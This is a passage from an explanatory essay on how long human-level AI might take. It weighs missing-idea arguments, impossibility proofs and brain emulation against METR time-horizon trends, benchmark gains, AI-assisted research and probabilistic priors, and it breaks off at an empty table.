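If these are true, the date is very uncertain, but it need not be distant. A timeline of centuries also requires that the discoveries be numerous, or that at least one of them be very hard. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks says that new research ideas usually need 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that some need much longer. By his count, neural networks took about sixty years, and people declared them dead many times along the way.

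A simple model shows how much the timeline depends on the number of missing discoveries and whether they have to come in order. Suppose each discovery takes 20 years on average, the top of Brooks's usual range, and has the same chance of arriving each year until it is made.

| Discoveries needed | Median wait if each must follow the last | Chance of all within 30 years | Median wait if researchers can pursue all at once | Chance of all within 30 years |
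|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 years | 78% | 14 years | 78% |
| 3 | 53 years | 19% | 32 years | 47% |
| 5 | 93 years | 2% | 41 years | 28% |
| 10 | 193 years | Under 0.01% | 54 years | 8% |
| 14 | 273 years | Under 0.01% | 61 years | 3% |

In this model, the median arrival date is about 2300 if 14 discoveries are needed and researchers can't start on one until they have finished the one before. If they can work on all 14 at once, the median wait is 61 years. A single discovery so hard that it takes about 395 years on average, which is closer to the alchemy story, also gives a median near 2300. But as in Hanson's argument about lumpiness, this doesn't rule out an early arrival, because the chance of success in the next 30 years is about 7%.

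The second premise matters just as much. Someone who is 80% sure that current methods fall short must still account for the other 20% of cases. If current methods would succeed within a few decades in those cases, the chance of human-level AI by then is at least 20%, whatever the table shows for the rest. Ruling out human-level AI in the next few decades therefore requires near-certainty that something essential is missing.

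The Oxford physicist David Deutsch agrees that something essential is missing but doesn't infer a date from that. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to imitate any physical object, including a brain. He thought the field had made no progress towards AGI because nobody understands how people create new explanations, which he considers a problem more for philosophy than for programming. He also thought it plausible that only one idea was missing, though it would have to be one of the best anyone has ever had. That puts him in the first row of the table, although he wouldn't accept its 20-year average. Deutsch rejects extending a trend without explaining what drives it, an objection that applies to Hanson's steady pace as much as to forecasts of rapid progress.

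### What current systems are said to lack

Critics of short timelines drew up several lists of unsolved problems in 2025 and 2026. The lists overlap, and three problems come up repeatedly.

The first is continual learning. A person learns all day, but a language model normally stops learning when its training ends. After that it can use the text it is given, but this doesn't change its underlying knowledge. Brooks thinks a coherent conversational agent would need some form of memory for past events, and probably continuous updating of the model as well. He says researchers are working on both but have some way to go. GPT-5 did badly on long-term memory in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

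Data efficiency means learning from few examples. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top rank of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating 971,000 games between people. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of nonstop play. It then played a vast number of games against versions of itself. People reach a high standard with far less practice than that.

Generalisation is the ability to handle situations unlike those in the training data. A child who has seen a few photographs of bananas recognises a cartoon of one, but an image classifier trained on photographs may not. Longer lists of what is missing also include reliability, learning from video, and planning at several levels. For example, someone who wants a sandwich plans to fetch bread, and to do that plans a route to the kitchen.

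These are real weaknesses, but a missing ability doesn't always point to a missing idea. Brooks (2017) argued that machines were a long way from improving their own software, because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. In his 2026 scorecard he credits coding assistants with real progress, though he calls their field narrow. The transformer, the network design behind these assistants, was already in print when he made the argument. Later progress came mostly from larger models, more training and a great deal of engineering, so this gap closed without another discovery on the scale he seemed to have in mind. Continual learning might or might not turn out the same way.

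People who agree that a good deal is missing can still disagree widely about the date. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, counts the lack of continual learning among the main faults of current systems. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, reports that he expects agents that work like an employee or intern in about ten years. Brooks also thinks a good deal is missing, but he estimates centuries. They differ over how hard they expect the remaining problems to be, and a list of problems can't settle that. Not knowing which ideas are missing also doesn't show that they are far away.

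### Can a machine do it at all?

Some critics go further than Brooks, who has always held that human-level AI is possible in principle. But he wonders whether people are clever enough to build it. He told Malik that orcas solve hard problems when they hunt seals, but nobody expects them to start smelting metal, and that people may have limits of their own. If people aren't clever enough, human-level AI will never arrive, even though it is physically possible.

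In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith restate the case from their earlier book that the obstacle is mathematical. They argue that people, and the processes that show intelligence, are complex systems whose behaviour cannot be captured by any kind of model that anyone can produce, with or without a computer. They particularly emphasise open-ended, non-ergodic environments. In an ergodic system, a long enough record of the past shows how often each kind of event occurs, so a model fitted to the record will keep working. In a non-ergodic system, the record can mislead because the system keeps moving into conditions it has never been in. People live in such a world, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no achievable model could guide a machine through it.

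Their opponents cite two theoretical results. Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough neural network can match any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes. The theorems guarantee that such a network exists, but not that training would find it or that it would work outside that range. The more serious reply relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process. A brain is a physical process, so a computer could simulate one. Landgrebe and Smith say this argument has serious problems. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that a simulation is possible, and the simulation might need more computing power than anyone could ever build.

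A simpler objection to Landgrebe and Smith's case is that modelling a complex system well enough to predict it is much harder than building something that performs equally well. A weather model can produce a year of realistic weather, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year. In the same way, a machine could do a lawyer's job without predicting what any particular lawyer would say. People also manage in a non-ergodic world with finite brains, limited experience and no complete model of it. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a brain is a complex system, while software is only a model. But they would then need to show that this difference prevents software from doing the same work, and the unpredictability of brains doesn't show that.

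Landgrebe and Smith also argue that AI systems' scores on standard tests are unreliable, because test questions leak into training data, some tests are flawed, and companies optimise for them. Where this is true, the evidence of progress is weaker than it looks, but human-level AI is no less possible. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists several other authors who dispute that AGI is feasible.

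### A proof about learning from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a narrower claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking of human cognition as a form of computation can be useful. But they say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic project could supply them. They conclude that any systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

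Their proof concerns an idealised engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves acceptably in new situations noticeably more often than random choice would. This is a very low standard, which makes the result striking if it holds. The reasoning goes as follows:

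1. Suppose the engineer has a fast method that finds such a program whenever there is one, whatever the source of the examples.
2. She could then use it on a different puzzle. Someone hands her a source of examples and promises that either a short program fits it perfectly or no short program does better than chance. She has to say which.
3. She runs her method and tests the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beats chance, a perfect short program exists, and if it doesn't, there is none.
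4. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard. A fast solution to it would therefore give a fast solution to every problem whose answers are easy to check, including thousands that have defeated all attempts for decades.
5. Most computer scientists believe that no such solution exists. If they are right, the engineer's fast method doesn't exist either.

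Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language scholars, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem, and described it as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The theorem is meant to hold "whatever the source of the examples", and *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that this is where the proof fails. The abstract and informal introduction of the paper containing the theorem are about human behaviour, but the proof in its appendix covers any source of examples that a computer can generate reasonably quickly. Human behaviour is one particular source and may be much easier to learn than the hardest one.

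Encryption shows how large the difference can be. In one possible source of examples, each situation is a message and the correct behaviour is the same message encrypted with a secret key. A short program containing the key reproduces every example, but if the encryption is good, no learner can find that program in a reasonable time. Sources like this make the general problem hard. Human behaviour, however, is full of regularities that others can pick up, which is how children learn to speak. The proof does not depend on the examples coming from people, so it would apply equally to learning to recognise handwritten digits, which computers have done well for decades.

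Guerzhoy thinks there are two obstacles to repairing the proof, though he does not claim to have proved that learning will lead to AGI. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. It would also have to allow for the fact that every learning system favours some patterns over others, which may make the system well suited to human data. Van Rooij and colleagues can fairly reply that nobody has proved human behaviour easy to learn either. But the theorem does not settle whether it is, so it gives no reason to expect a wait of centuries. The theorem also does not cover machines that learn by trial and error instead of copying people, or machines that nobody trains.

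### Copying a brain

Hanson considers brain emulation slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, work out how each type of cell responds to its inputs, and run the whole network on a computer. This approach does not depend on learning from examples of behaviour. If it worked, engineers would have a human-level mind without knowing which features of the brain make it intelligent. Emulation is therefore a direct reply to the argument from missing ideas, because it requires much more limited knowledge about cells instead of a theory of intelligence.

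Simulating a brain may still be slow. Brooks (2017) pointed to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Scientists had known its full wiring diagram for roughly thirty years, and hundreds of people had studied it, but by its own account the OpenWorm project was not yet halfway to simulating the animal. Brooks suggested that people hoping to upload themselves to a computer would have to wait "another couple of centuries". A wiring diagram is not enough for a simulation because it doesn't record how strong each connection is or how the cells change over time.

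The evidence has improved since he wrote. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation with very simple model neurons, which correctly predicted the responses of many of the fly's cells during feeding and grooming. This suggests that some of a brain's behaviour can be recovered from its wiring with little extra theory, though the simulation is far from a complete working fly.

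The number of neurons in the largest complete wiring diagram grew about 460-fold between the worm's in 1986 and the fly's in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times as many as a fly's. If growth continued at that average rate, scientists would have a complete human diagram around 2107. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and scanning could speed up or stall. Even with the diagram, scientists would still have to measure how the cells behave and find enough computing power to simulate them.

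## The case for decades or less, from measured trends

People who expect human-level AI within decades look at how quickly AI's measured abilities are rising. They rarely claim to know which ideas human-level AI still needs. They argue that scores are rising fast on tests that have little in common, that AI is already close to the maximum score on some of these tests, and that AI now does part of the research that improves AI, which could speed up progress.

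In November 2026 several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts to dates only months or a few years away. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves AI, in 2027. According to the magazine, most people who share his fears still think the worst risks are more likely to be a few years away. In his AI newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. The case against a wait of centuries does not depend on such early dates.

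### Measuring ability in hours of human work

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then has an AI model try each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

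METR (2026) put the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Three years later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. That is about 270 times as long, or a doubling every four and a half months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found slower growth over a longer period, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019.

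METR says "at least" 16 hours because Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and even the larger current set has too few long tasks for reliable estimates above 16 hours.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always require the same gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

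This correction affects the early growth more than the recent growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports horizons of 4 minutes, an hour and a half, and 12 hours for three Claude models released about a year apart. The first gain, roughly 22-fold, includes the range that Fithian found to be easy. The second gain is entirely above that range and is still eightfold, or a doubling every four months.

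In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published their results under a title that begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

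### Research mathematics and unfamiliar games

Scores on two other tests rose even more steeply. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) put the best score at launch at about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank to 43 problems. But the corrections can't account for most of the rise. Even if errors had made two-fifths of the old problems impossible to get right, a model as strong as Astra should have scored more than half on the rest. The best model at launch solved only two or three of the 50 problems. A more serious limitation is that every problem has a definite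 answer that a program can check, while mathematicians also have to decide which problems are worth working on.

ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can learn something new. It puts the system into small games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the common software through which every model plays. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI, so the difference between these two scores is not progress over time.

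These results weaken the previous section's claim that AI cannot handle situations unlike its training data. They don't refute it, because the games are tiny worlds that respond immediately to every move, and developers can train their systems on similar games once a test's format is public.

A nearly perfect score on a test doesn't mean that AI is close to human level. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first ARC test and 0.37% on the third. Someone who looked only at the first test would have thought the problem almost solved. The faster AI systems reach top scores on tests, the less we can learn from those scores about how much is left to do, although the speed itself is evidence of rapid progress.

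### How much AI research AI now does

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a November report with the same main title, OpenAI (2026) estimated how often its agents (models that can act on a computer) completed real research tasks by themselves.

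| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on 4–8 hour tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task at which they succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. This growth is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, and it was measured on people's actual work instead of a test. But Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which could explain part of the growth. Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring model training but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

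Anthropic's figure rose even faster. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from below 1% six months earlier. These ratings call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

Researchers from METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff for the group's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one index. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

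Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also lists weaknesses in its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

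Outside Anthropic the acceleration is much less visible. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's general index of ability, the leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Epoch AI itself estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but research also uses staff, data and computing power for experiments.

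### One doubling of the pace, or many

Predictions about centuries depend heavily on whether the speed-up continues. At twice the old pace, the 372-year wait that AI Impacts derived from Hanson's survey would shrink to 186 years, which is still a very long timeline. If the pace kept doubling every year, AI would make the same progress in less than eight years. Continued doubling would require a self-sustaining loop, in which each generation of AI speeds up research enough to make the next generation arrive sooner.

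There is no good evidence of such a loop yet. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly helps their researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights. Anthropic wrote in June that AI able to design and build its own successor was "not inevitable" and did not exist yet.

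Anthropic's safety policy also calls for stronger precautions when AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that in its stock market filing of 10 November, the company now treats this threshold as reached, either because it has been crossed or because it is close enough. A doubled pace is what the start of a self-improvement loop would look like, though it is not itself a loop.

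METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident in its final assessment. Even if that assessment is right, the absence of a bottleneck for one year is little evidence about whether a self-improvement loop could continue for ten years.

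### Erdil's case for several decades

Someone can accept most of these measurements and still expect a longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) defended his median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work and gave it around a 30% chance of happening within ten years.

One of Erdil's reasons is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years improving abilities such as seeing and moving, so they are easy for people but hard for machines. Arithmetic is hard for people and easy for machines. Erdil infers that AI's advantage in speed and cost will shrink as it takes on work that suits human brains better. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at long research tasks that AI has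 to do on its own.

Such tasks are expensive because an agent generates a lot of text at every step. OpenAI's figures from 2026 fit this part of Erdil's argument. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth. The researchers got a lot of work for this, with each running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent shifts a day. But the cost of computing could still delay the automation of everyone's work for years.

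Erdil bases his date partly on an estimate of when there will be enough computing power. He assumes that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^25 for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10^21, roughly one two-thousandth of the human total. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on it, AI will have about 10^26 operations a second in 20 years, ten times the human total.

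This calculation estimates when AI could replace a whole workforce. The first system with human-level ability would need only enough computing power to run itself, so it could arrive well before 2045 even if Erdil is right about everything else. The estimate for a single brain is also very uncertain.

His other reason is that fast growth usually slows. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. He therefore expects a longer wait than the roughly eight years he gets by assuming Nvidia's revenue keeps growing at a constant rate. If the revenue instead grew by the same amount each year, the wait would be centuries. Although he is a leading advocate of longer timelines, he calls that forecast "clearly too pessimistic". He expects growth to speed up again once AI has automated much of the economy, as people reinvest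 the extra output in chips and further automation.

Erdil did not expect AI progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, because research needs not only ideas but also real-world data and computing power for experiments. METR's 2026 estimate of a near-doubling at Anthropic, with most of the economy still unautomated, is a counterexample if it holds up. It is still far from the tenfold acceleration that he gave about a 10% chance of happening within a decade.

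### How much the trend would have to slow

METR's measurements allow a rough check on whether human-level AI could take centuries. The table shows how long AI would take to reach a 50% horizon of a month of full-time work (about 167 hours), a year (2,000 hours) and a 40-year career (80,000 hours) at different growth rates. It starts from a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026.

| Time for the horizon to double | A month of work | A year of work | A 40-year career |
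|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 7 months | 2 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 2 years | 7 years | 14 years | 25 years |
| 16 years | 54 years | 111 years | 197 years |

A career-long project is a very demanding target, and few human jobs include one. The doubling time would still have to rise from four months to about 16 years, a 48-fold slowdown, for AI to take two centuries to reach it. With a sixfold slowdown, AI would reach it in only 25 years. A forecaster with a very long timeline therefore has to believe that the trend will nearly stop, or that the horizon leaves out something human-level AI needs.

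The data cannot rule out that progress will nearly stop. METR has seen no sign that growth is slowing, but it notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, looks just like exponential growth. Small changes in the early data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. But the measurements count against ruling out an early arrival of human-level AI, because that would require near-certainty that the curve will flatten soon or that it measures the wrong thing.

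### Which objections could add centuries

The common objection that adoption is slow mostly concerns when human-level AI will be widely used, which comes after it is built. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators to graphs of ability. Market indicators measure how much people use AI and what they will pay for it, which can lag well behind what it can do. Weak demand can still be indirect evidence of limited ability, since firms have good reason to buy a cheap machine that does a whole job.

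Human-level AI only has to do intellectual work, so a lack of physical skill would not delay it, but it could delay the full automation of labour by decades. At a steady pace, Aaron Dollar's estimate for robotic grasping in Hanson's survey would imply millennia, though Dollar thought progress was speeding up. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to fields beyond software, including self-driving. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

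Reliability is a more direct problem for the argument from trends. A 50% horizon is the length of task at which a model fails half the time, and nobody would hire a lawyer with that failure rate. It also hides consistent weaknesses. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. When METR requires 80% success instead of 50%, the horizons are shorter but grow at a similar rate. For Mythos Preview, Naam gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, a quarter of the minimum estimate for its 50% horizon. At the recent pace, the 80% horizon would reach that minimum after two doublings, or eight months.

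The gap is much larger in real work. Naam estimates from the companies' own data that agents complete 80% of research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or nine minutes at Google. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from test scores give lengths 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so it could delay a forecast by 20 months if task lengths double every four months, or by ten years if they double every two years, but not by centuries.

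Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. He finds that between June and October the 80% length at OpenAI rose far more slowly than the forecasts implied. A few months at one company are weak evidence for a long-run rate, especially when OpenAI's success on longer tasks rose quickly over much of the same year. If he is right, reliable AI could take decades longer than METR's graph suggests. The delay would reach centuries only if reliability improved at close to the rate in the table's last row.

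Models' poor judgement could cause such a delay. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate, but most jobs involve other people and aims that nobody has fully spelled out. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and a program rewards the ones that work. Developers can't easily do this for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

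If skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgement, even slowly, the delay is probably years or decades. If it does not, AI may have to learn judgement from real outcomes, which come no faster for a machine than for a person. A method that needed thousands of examples of ten-year research programmes could take a very long time to learn. This is a version of Brooks's argument that an essential idea is missing, with the advantage that people can test it.

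The tests so far don't show how fast judgement is improving. OpenAI's researchers say that agents still lack "research taste", but one of them had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. METR's result is the first measurement on new tasks, so it can't show a trend. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also began close to zero, and the best passed 60% within six months, but those games can be scored automatically, and nobody has yet written a program that can tell whether a research idea is any good.

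## The case for a wide range that includes centuries

Measured trends suggest that human-level AI is at most decades away, but a missing idea could delay it much longer, and no test so far shows which will decide the date. Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. He thinks most people should hold broad timelines, which spread the probability over a wide range of dates, rather than short or long ones.

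One of Ord's reasons for a wide range is that intelligent, well-informed people still disagree about the date. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that hardly any of the people outside it see the matter more clearly. Ord points out that when two equally capable people disagree, the other person sees it more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from many fields, so no individual can easily judge everything they know.

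His other reason is that experts' own forecasts are already wide. Epoch AI summarised the leading estimates in 2023, and each had an 80% interval of at least 50 years. Even Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, gave a wide range in the early 2026 forecast that Ord quotes.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| What has to arrive | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims, and that doubles the pace of science and technology |
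| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2029 |
| 50% chance by | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% chance by | Some time after 2050 | 2126 |

The two men forecast different events, so the eight-year gap between their medians is not purely a disagreement about speed. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five. He thinks it would be better to say that the event could come anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a 20% chance that it falls outside that range. Kokotajlo has since said that he expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, so his current forecast may be different.

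Ord's argument counts against confidence in early dates as well as late ones. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI comparable to a country full of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ord gives only about a one in five chance that his own threshold will be crossed within five years. But he puts only a tenth of his probability on dates after 2126, so he thinks it possible but unlikely that human-level AI will take more than a century.

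He also doesn't think that wide uncertainty lets people pick whichever date in the range suits them. He compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

### Five years or five hundred

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, held a similar view decades earlier. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) asked when human-level AI would arrive and answered "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He had already given this range in 1972, because researchers had not fully identified the main problems they had to solve. He thought a single stroke of genius might bring human-level AI within a few years, or it might take many successive discoveries.

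McCarthy had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he expected it to require fundamental new ideas. He did not think that a thousandfold increase in computer speed or bigger neural networks would be enough, and he rejected the idea, which he attributed to Kurzweil, that AI performance doubles every two years. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres reports McCarthy's 1978 estimate that success would take 1.7 Einsteins, several more physicists as great as Maxwell and Faraday, and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's funding.

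He therefore agreed with Brooks that essential ideas were missing, but he concluded more carefully than Brooks that human-level AI could take either five years or 500. Bigger neural networks have since achieved far more than his slides suggest he expected, but partly because of a new idea, the transformer.

The 500-year range predates McCarthy's use of it. In a 1960 paper on partnership between people and computers, J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group's estimate that machines would not do much important military thinking alone until 1980. This left about 15 years in which people and computers would think together, but he added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*).

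The statistician I. J. Good gave a much narrower range in 1959. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes his guess that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within the period he was considering, would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is roughly 13 to 30 years, or between 1972 and 1989. Licklider's range still has more than four centuries to run, so it is less likely to be wrong than Good's but also much less informative.

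### A forecast from almost no knowledge

McCarthy did not say how he arrived at his numbers, but an old rule of probability gives a very similar range. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely someone should think it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes that before the first trial every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

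The rule also works for things that have never happened. If each year of AI research is a trial that could have produced human-level AI, the field has had about 70 failures between the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where it is usually said to have begun, and 2026. After *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next trial fails too is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), here 71/72. If it does, the chance for the following year is 72/73, and so on. The chance of another 100 failures is the product of 100 such fractions, in which nearly everything cancels:

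71/72 × 72/73 × … × 170/171 = 71/171, or about 42%

For any number of further years *m*, the chance of no success is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

| Years from 2026 | Chance that human-level AI has arrived | Chance that it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 88% |
| 30 | 30% | 70% |
| 71 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 58% | 42% |
| 200 | 74% | 26% |
| 500 | 88% | 12% |

The long tail comes from not knowing the arrival rate. If the rate were known to be constant, with a median wait of 71 years, the chance of no success would be 14% after 200 years and below 1% after 500. Under Laplace's rule, which treats the rate as unknown, each further year of failure makes a low rate more likely, so the chance of no success falls much more slowly.

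When McCarthy gave his talk in 2004, the field was 48 years old. The rule would have given a 9% chance of success within five years and a 9% chance of a wait longer than 500, so his range was close to the rule's 80% interval. For long periods, doubling the period roughly halves the rule's chance that success takes longer than that. If the last 10% of Ord's probability shrinks in the same way, about 5% falls after 2226.

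### Davidson's lower starting point

Laplace's rule gives absurd results at the start. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the basic method but lets the forecaster start from a more sensible guess. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

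His method requires four choices:

- the chance of success on the first trial
- the date from which to start counting failures
- what counts as one trial
- how firmly the forecaster holds the first guess, which determines how quickly failures lower it

The first choice matters most, and to make it Davidson looked at how often people have achieved comparable things. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years, but he lowered the resulting estimate because the list contained only successes. He also assumed that history contains two technological developments that transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggested a chance below 1 in 130 a year. A comparison with well-known mathematical conjectures gave about 1 in 170. He considered all these comparisons weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300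 as his central value.

If the first-year chance is 1/*N* and the forecaster holds it about as firmly as Davidson prefers, the chance of no success in the next *m* years becomes (*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. With 70 failures by 2026, the formula gives these results:

| Chance in the first year of research | Median wait from 2026 | No success in 100 years | No success in 200 years |
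|---|---|---|---|
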